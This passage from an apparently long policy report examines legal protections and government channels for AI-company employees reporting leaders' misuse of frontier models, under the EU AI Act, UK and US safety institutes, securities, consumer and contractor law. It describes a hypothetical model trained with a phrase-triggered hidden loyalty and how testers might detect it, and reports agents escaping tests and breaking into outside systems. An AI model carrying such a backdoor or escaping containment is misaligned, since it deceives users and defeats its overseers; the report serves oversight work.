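- reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the accused.

A chief executive who can delete a model's logs fits the second condition quite well.

### The engineer in San Francisco

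The people most likely to see the misuse may not have much of this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, and an engineer employed there could rely on the Irish law that implements the directive. An engineer who works in California under a Californian contract probably could not, since a court there would ordinarily apply Californian law to a dismissal.

California law may not cover a report to Brussels either. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government agency, which might conceivably include a foreign one, but the reported conduct must break American law, so a breach of the AI Act would not qualify on that ground alone. The engineer would have a better argument for protection when reporting the break-in, which is also a crime under American law, although no court is known to have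 decided whether Section 1102.5 covers such a report to a foreign agency.

The safer course is to report the same facts to California's attorney general and keep the European report anonymous. Protection for the Californian report might not cover the European one. A colleague in Dublin who learned the facts through work could report them with the directive's protection.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might help a little. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that Meta did not sign. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against staff who inform authorities about systemic risks. If a signatory dismissed an engineer in San Francisco, the AI Office could ask about it, but the code gives the engineer no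 right to sue.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models are in four articles of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand the documents a company has to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can do this when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts.
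- Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with the act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can fine a company that ignores its orders, even though Article 93 calls them "requests".

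These orders concern the European market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or switching off a model inside the company, and a model that the Commission has recalled from Europe could keep running in California. The AI Office must also consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, before it evaluates a model. This consultation takes time, and more people learn about the inquiry.

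It's also doubtful that the Commission can question the accused. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* ties interviews and inspections of premises to investigations of AI systems, such as chatbots, not of the models underneath them. When the Commission investigates a model, it may have to rely on what the company sends, so an insider who knows which records exist would be as useful to the Commission as to California's attorney general.

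Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the problem, but does not have to. An employee could write to a member of the panel, although the AI Office's own tool is more clearly a protected channel.

### What the Commission has used so far

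By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and their training data.

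In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the scientific panel contributed questions and that the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment. The replies arrived on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports, eight days after California sued OpenAI.

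Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a measure under Article 93 or fined a provider under Article 101. No alert from the panel is publicly known.

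Companies have not reported every incident to the AI Office. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. An employee could have told the AI Office about the incident anonymously.

The AI Office would probably understand a technical report better than most public bodies, but it has few people to investigate one. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the office employs around 125 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate that about 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit.

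No AI company can dismiss the Commission's officials or cut their budget. Pressure from Washington is a more serious concern. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the EU announced a fine for Google in July. The American government can also obstruct an inquiry more directly. Export-control orders delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos for months, and an EU official admitted this could happen again.

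### Does the act reach a model that nobody can buy?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Yet a Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both statements can be true if companies have duties during training that the Commission will not usually enforce until something goes wrong.

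The AI Act's text gives the Commission some support for using its powers on unreleased models. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations, which can happen well before release. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the powers before release still raises "complex interpretive questions", because the act is designed around products entering a market.

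Most of this argument is about accidents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, has said the Commission can enforce the act from the testing phase if a provider suffers "a loss of control" that affects the EU's internal market, but a chief executive who orders a break-in has not lost control of the model. The act's exclusion for research would do little to help that chief executive, since reading a critic's email is not research. The Commission would still have to show that the model was on the EU market.

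Its best argument comes from the act's preamble, which exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the converse, treating internal use as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using the model to break into a journalist's account would therefore count if the journalist were in Paris, but not if they were in Chicago. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

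It also matters which training run the model came from. The guidelines treat all versions a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the chief executive used a version without safeguards of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the act already applied. If the model came from a new training run and nobody outside the company had used it, that argument would be much weaker. An engineer who knows the model's origin should include it in the report, because the AI Office may not know it.

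### Can misuse by leaders be a systemic risk?

The strictest duties concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks the Commission has named, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The code of practice does not exempt harm caused by a provider's leaders, but a company's risk assessment is unlikely to mention it.

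The break-in is too small to fit easily within the code's description of cyber offence, which is about large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The concealment case is much stronger. Leaders who suppress a test result on biological weapons have probably failed in their duty to assess and mitigate the risk, at least once the model is on sale in the EU. If they also send the AI Office a false assessment in reply to a request, the Commission can fine the company for misleading it.

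The code's description of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers". This could cover the private-use case if the leaders aimed their messages at European voters or legislators, though the leaders would probably reply that the model had never been on the market. If they tried to influence only American politics, the Commission would have trouble showing a risk at EU level.

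### A hidden loyalty before and after release

Suppose an engineer finds that the company's leaders are training a model to favour them when it advises governments. If the engineer reports this to the AI Office before release, the Commission can ask for the training records and safety tests, relying on its view that the duties begin with pre-training. The company could answer that the act does not yet apply, and nobody knows who would win. The company might still cooperate if it plans to sell the model in Europe, because the Commission could restrict the model as soon as it went on sale. To avoid this, the leaders could release the model only in the United States, where the Commission could not restrict it.

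Once the model is released in Europe, the argument about testing no longer applies. Slanted advice to ministers is close to the code's description of harmful manipulation, and the Commission could evaluate the model and order its withdrawal. The Commission would first have to find the loyalty, which a model might show only to certain users or in response to a particular phrase. The engineer may know that phrase, and without it the AI Office's evaluators could test the model for months and find nothing.

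## Can a government AI safety institute do more than listen?

Government testers in Britain and the United States often have access to a model before the public does, so they could start checking an engineer's claim about a hidden loyalty without demanding anything from the company. But they get models by agreement and cannot order a company to do anything. The European Commission's AI Office has binding powers, but it might first have to argue about whether it can use them before a model is released.

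### How the two bodies get models

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers of its own. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that worked with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and recruiting excellent technical staff on less than private-sector pay.

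The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and was renamed after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

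The US centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Companies frequently give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

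The US centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

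### What their tests can show

In early December 2026, the UK institute published results from a new cyberattack test that its experts had expected to use for several months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50, using tactics the institute had never seen in its tests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, which lacked the public model's barriers against cyberattacks.

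People who can design such a test and recognise a new kind of attack would understand most technical reports from an employee. But the test measured what a model can do, which doesn't establish how leaders used it. In the break-in case, the institute might confirm that the model could have penetrated the regulator's network, but it could not tell from the model alone whether the chief executive had ordered the break-in.

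The institutes would be more useful in the concealment case. Both study biological risks, so one of them may already have tested the model that the leaders described as safe. If it had found that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, it would have evidence against the leaders' statement without needing the company's records. In the private-use case, testing would add almost nothing, because nobody disputes what the model can do.

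### Would the law protect a report to them?

Neither body appears to advertise a way for insiders to report concerns. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, but the only contact it lists is for media inquiries. The UK institute's home page links to its research, grants and jobs, but not to a reporting channel. An employee could still write to either body, or to a tester they know, but would have no published promise of confidentiality or a reply.

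British law matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The wrongdoing can take place abroad. Outside the company, workers are most clearly protected when they report to a "prescribed person", a body the government has listed to receive reports on a particular subject. They must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within that body's subject.

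The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on the list, but the government amends the list, so an employee should check the current version. The institute is part of a government department, but the act's separate protection for reports to ministers covers only people who work for certain public bodies, not employees of private companies.

A DeepMind worker who reports to the institute could still be protected, but would have to meet more conditions. The report must be reasonable in all the circumstances and not made for personal gain. Usually the worker must also have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or have reason to fear retaliation for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the subject, a fear that the employer would destroy the evidence can also be enough. The employer could contest several of these points in a tribunal. In the private-use case, the worker's claim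 may fail at the start because there is no crime, breach or danger to report.

In California, section 1102.5 should protect an engineer who reports a breach of law to the US centre, because the centre is a government agency. If the engineer reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the centre would have to count as "a federal authority" under SB 53, which doesn't define the phrase. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, so a company could argue that the centre, as a testing body, doesn't qualify.

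That argument is not very strong. If "federal authority" meant a body with jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, the phrase would currently protect nobody, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. The centre also evaluates these kinds of danger. But no court is known to have decided the point, so it would again be safer to send the same report to California's attorney general. Protection is even less certain for a report from California to the UK institute, for the same reasons as for a report to Brussels.

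### What an institute could do about a hidden loyalty

Suppose the engineer gives an institute the phrase that activates the model's loyalty to the company's leaders, and the institute already has access to the model. Its testers could ask the model 200 policy questions, once with the phrase and once without it, and count how often the advice favours the leaders. If that happened 20 times without the phrase and 150 times with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The testers could do this within days and without a court order.

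The leaders might have added the loyalty after the institute received its version, or given the institute a version without it. If the testers reach the model through the company's servers, the company may be able to see their questions, including the secret phrase. The agreement may limit what the institute can test for. Even a clear result wouldn't show who trained the behaviour into the model, or whether they meant to.

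The US centre has useful experience because it looks for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems, though NIST mentions this work only in connection with adversaries' systems. The centre also evaluates the capabilities of American models, so it might be allowed to search one of them for a secret loyalty, but its director would have to decide to treat an American company with the same suspicion as a foreign one.

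The institute could also ask the company for the training records. The company could refuse, and its leaders would learn from the request that someone had talked. Friendly contacts among the staff might help, but they have reason to be careful. Koch and two co-authors report that one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, but they dispute this. Whoever is right, an employee who gets an informal call from a government tester will probably hesitate to answer questions.

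The institute's remaining option is to pass the matter to someone with more power. A confidentiality agreement might prevent it from sharing test results, but would be less likely to cover a letter from an employee. A prosecutor could still act only if there were a crime, and there may not be one until the model is on sale. British police would also need American help to get records from California. The US centre could more easily approach American enforcement agencies, but it also works with defence and intelligence agencies, and the engineer's identity becomes harder to protect as more people read the warning.

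The Commerce Department, which includes the US centre, can restrict a model more forcefully. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Fall took part in the talks about restoring access. But those controls were meant to keep the models from foreigners. Similar controls would not necessarily stop a company's leaders from using a disloyal model in California or selling it to the American government.

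A government can also stop its own officials from using the model, which requires no power over the company. A hidden loyalty that slants advice to officials does its harm through those officials, so a ban could prevent much of the damage in that country. The UK institute is well placed to recommend one. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November 2026, and he relayed the institute's concerns about losing control of AI to a committee of lawmakers. Burnham would probably also read a warning from them about a particular model, and he could act on evidence too weak for a court.

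### Do companies cooperate because the institutes are weak?

Companies can give an unreleased model, without its safeguards, to a government tester that cannot fine them, and learn about its flaws from experts at little legal risk. If the tester could halt the model, companies' lawyers would want to approve every answer. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, one of the UK institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of important models. California can compel answers from OpenAI, but alleges that it got very little. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since OpenAI was defending itself against California and getting free testing from the institute, but leaders accused of misuse would also be defending themselves.

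The institute found out in September 2026 how easily it could lose access to new models. Business Standard reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that a British official had confirmed the request. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted.

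Nothing suggests that the companies were hiding misconduct, but a chief executive who was doing so could use the same freedom, and 17 days is enough time to delete logs. Voluntary testing is therefore a good way to find flaws when a company wants to find them, but a poor way to investigate its leaders. The institutes could probably keep most of the benefits of voluntary testing if a different body could compel access in an emergency, although companies might become more guarded if they expected the testers to call in that body.

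Britain has not created such a power over frontier companies. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach would do little about a model that a chief executive uses privately in San Francisco.

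### The White House Accord

The American government has responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes commitments to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force.

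The accord's wording is poorly suited to addressing misuse by leaders. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But a model with a hidden loyalty, or one that hacks a regulator on the chief executive's orders, works as some of its designers intended. An auditor who interpreted the job more broadly could still be useful, because an outsider with regular access may notice things management would rather not disclose. However, the company chooses how much to show the auditor, and the reported terms include no channel for employees.

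On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which he said he had formed following the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the federal personnel office. The force is supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives a similar list of groups, which does not include the companies' employees.

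As of early October, the White House had not said what authority the force would have, or given it any role in enforcing the accord. An employee could write to Clayton, who can reach the president quickly, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would treat the force as a federal authority. The force's independence would depend on whom the misuse helped. If leaders were secretly using a model to help the president's allies, the employee would be reporting them to officials who answer to the president.

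## Do securities, consumer-protection and contracting laws give employees a federal route?

Private-sector employees have no general federal protection when they report wrongdoing. LawAI describes a patchwork of statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food safety, but none was written for AI. An employee of an AI company can still get federal protection, and sometimes a large reward, if the misuse also deceived investors or affected work for the government. If the misuse deceived customers, a federal agency has a reason to act, but federal law doesn't protect the employee for reporting to that agency.

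### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell the people who buy their shares. Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If an informant's original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC pays the informant 10% to 30% of the money collected. A $20 million penalty, collected in full, would earn the informant between $2 million and $6 million.

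An informant who wants an award can stay anonymous only by reporting through a lawyer, and must reveal their identity before the SEC pays. The SEC must also keep other informants' names confidential, although it can share information with prosecutors and may have to identify an informant to the defendant in a public case. It normally refuses awards to compliance staff, with exceptions such as when 120 days have passed since they raised the problem internally. It's unclear how the SEC would treat an AI company's safety staff, whose work resembles compliance in some ways.

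Under securities law, the employee has to connect the misuse to investors. A useful tip would identify what the company told investors, show that it was false or misleading, and explain why it mattered to the value of the shares. The company doesn't have to be publicly traded, because the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

The SEC could investigate the concealment case if the leaders repeated their false safety statement to investors. It could investigate the break-in case if the company told investors that it tightly controls its unreleased models while the chief executive was using one to hack a regulator, although the intrusion itself deceives no investor. A hidden loyalty would matter to investors because customers would probably leave if they discovered it.

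Even the private-use case might qualify at a listed company, which must disclose personal benefits to its top executives, such as private flights, once they total $10,000 in a year. Free use of a frontier model for an executive's own political ends looks like such a benefit, and the company must disclose it even if the board approved it. The leaders would probably reply that the lobbying served the company. The disclosure argument is untested, but it is one of the few ways to bring this case under an agency's authority.

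The SEC can subpoena documents and testimony, seek penalties, and ask a court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. A bar could remove a chief executive whom the board would not dismiss. However, the SEC has no power to halt a model itself, its investigations often take years, and it has little experience with misuse of frontier models. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites settled SEC charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing", which means exaggerating one's use of AI. In those cases, the SEC had to compare marketing claims with what the firms did, which is much easier than finding a loyalty hidden in a model.

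The SEC might also take a long time to read a tip. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. These figures don't give the odds of success, since awards often come years after a tip and many tips are useless. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that only 30 to 50 employees were sorting tips. An employee with urgent evidence should therefore explain in the tip's first paragraph how investors were deceived, and shouldn't rely on the SEC alone.

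### Why it matters whom the employee tells first

Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue an employer that punishes them, but only if they have gone to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC before the company dismissed him, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

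The SEC's rules now require employees to report to the SEC in writing before the retaliation to be protected by Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provisions. An engineer who tells Compliance on Monday, is fired on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday has no Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal. If the engineer had written to the SEC before being fired, they could have sued directly in federal court and sought double back pay.

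At listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report to a federal agency or a member of Congress, as well as those who report only internally. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. Wire fraud means cheating people of money or property through electronic communications, so the Act could cover an engineer who reports that the company is selling a disloyal model as an honest one. It would not cover a report about the break-in alone, because hacking isn't on the list.

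An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within another 180 days. An employee who wins can recover back pay, but it isn't doubled.

Sarbanes-Oxley has protected Anthropic's employees since the company listed in November, and it already protected Alphabet's and Meta's. OpenAI's employees generally can't rely on it until OpenAI lists or otherwise has to file public reports with the SEC. An OpenAI employee who wants federal protection for reporting a securities violation should therefore write to the SEC before telling anyone at the company.

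### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The SEC also forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

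In July 2024, a complaint to the SEC accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. Press reports had recently revealed that departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower awards. It asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one.

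By then, as LawAI recounts, OpenAI had apologised for the exit terms and promised to remove them from future contracts. The SEC has taken no publicly known action on the complaint. It usually investigates in private, so it may have quietly closed an investigation or never opened one. The complaint may still have encouraged OpenAI to change its contracts, but press coverage had already given the company a strong reason to do so.

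Even with vigorous enforcement, the rule would have limited effect because it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A confidentiality agreement that made an exception for the SEC could still deter an employee from writing to a government testing institute about a dangerous model. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement, but few employees would want to risk being sued.

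### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, even if it hasn't deceived investors. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm.

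A hidden loyalty fits the deception rule well. Customers who ask a model for advice assume that its makers haven't secretly trained it to serve the makers' interests, and would choose differently if they knew. The concealment case also fits if customers relied on the false safety statement. Hacking one critic has much less to do with consumer protection. The FTC might have a case over the leaders' private use of the model if they fed customers' conversations into their political work after promising to keep those conversations private.

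The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand if a company resists. It can order a company to stop a deceptive practice, and can seek an injunction in federal court while its own case continues. It has also obtained orders to delete models. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, settled FTC charges by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. That remedy would suit a model with a hidden loyalty. But Everalbum agreed to it in a settlement, and a frontier company would probably contest an order to delete a model worth billions.

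The FTC has only weak powers to make companies pay. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an FTC order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped the agency from using its quick method of recovering consumers' money.

The FTC has no award programme, and the FTC Act doesn't protect employees who report to it. An engineer in California could still rely on section 1102.5, but one in a state with weaker law might have no similar protection.

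The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026, so its staff already have some reason to want an insider's information, though the inquiry isn't known to have produced an order. The commission is independent of the companies but much less independent of the president. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and has since put its chairman on his Super Intelligence Force.

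### When the government is a customer

Two federal statutes protect employees of government contractors and subcontractors. Section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code covers work for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers work for most other agencies. Work for the intelligence agencies falls largely under separate rules. An employee who knows classified information needs specialist advice before telling anyone about it.

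The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract, or gross waste of federal money;
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract;
- a violation of law related to a contract;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The danger doesn't have to break a law or be as large as SB 53 requires. The text also doesn't expressly require the danger to come from the contract. But a company could argue that a law about contractors protects only reports connected with their government work, so an employee who can show a connection is safer.

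The report can go to an agency's inspector general, the official overseeing the contract, the Justice Department, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company who is responsible for investigating misconduct, but not to a newspaper. An inspector general can investigate and subpoena records but can't halt a model. The agency that buys the model can stop using it and may be able to cancel the contract. A military customer might do this over even a small risk of a hidden loyalty, without having to prove a crime.

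An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general. The agency can order the company to reinstate the employee, and the employee can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. The employer can't make staff sign these rights away. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so an employee whose allegations might embarrass the administration has reason to think carefully about which office to approach.

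Many frontier companies now do government work. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. In May 2026, it announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but left out Anthropic amid a dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

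These arrangements don't automatically cover every engineer. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI was an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from many of the rules for ordinary contracts, and it went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector. OpenAI could argue that the agreement isn't a contract under the statute, or that an engineer at the parent company doesn't work for the contractor. The employee's lawyer should check both points before relying on the law.

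If the company holds a covered contract, the hidden-loyalty case is the strongest. An engineer who finds the loyalty in a model intended for the Defense Department could report an abuse of authority or a violation related to the contract before the company delivers the model. The break-in has no obvious connection with a contract unless the chief executive used the government's version of the model, charged the computing time to the government or hacked the agency that supervises the work. The suppressed test in the concealment case could qualify as a danger to public health, especially if an agency was already using the model. The private-use case would probably need evidence that government money or equipment supported the leaders' political work.

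A company that knowingly sold the government a disloyal model might also have violated the False Claims Act, which forbids cheating the government of money. An employee can sue under it on the government's behalf. Beri and Baker put the employee's share at 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. The case begins under seal, which gives the Justice Department time to investigate before the company learns of it. But the act requires a claim for payment, so it can't help while the model is still in training and nobody has billed the government.

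### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would give AI workers protection without requiring a deceived investor or a government contract. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

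- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The break-in would easily qualify under the bill, since it is a federal crime committed with a model. The concealment case would too, because leaders who suppress evidence of a biological danger have not responded appropriately to it. A hidden loyalty in a model intended for officials might endanger national security even before the model's release. The private-use case would probably still fall outside the bill.

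Under the bill, workers could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the federal attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer with authority to address the misconduct. A government testing institute might not count, because it isn't a regulator. Independent directors might not count either, because they don't obviously "work for" the company.

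Under the bill, a worker who won a claim would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. Employers couldn't use contracts to remove these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The bill defines an employer broadly enough to include individual officers, so a worker could bring a claim against the chief executive personally.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarises the bill as generally giving workers six years to file, but that limit applies to lawsuits. Before suing, a worker would have to complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days. Those complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation-safety law, which allows 90 days to file. Unless Congress or a court clarified the deadline, a worker who waited a year to complain could lose the claim.

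The aviation law does help an employee whose company gives another reason for the punishment, because it puts most of the burden of proof on the employer, as SB 53 does. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns.

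Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. By June 2026, however, the committee had taken no action and only one of its 23 members had cosponsored the bill, according to Legisletter.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, therefore tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill in June. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so an amendment has a better chance than a separate bill that a committee can ignore. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 text already covered them.

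In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November, and members were pressing for other changes to the defence bill that month. Neither the bill nor the amendment is known to have become law by early December. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Grassley will have to reintroduce the bill.

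### Would rewards bring more people forward?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no awards. Beri and Baker think that an AI whistleblower programme should pay whistleblowers, and that it may need to offer a higher percentage than the SEC does. They draw on economic research and 30 past whistleblowing cases. They picked the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news articles and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

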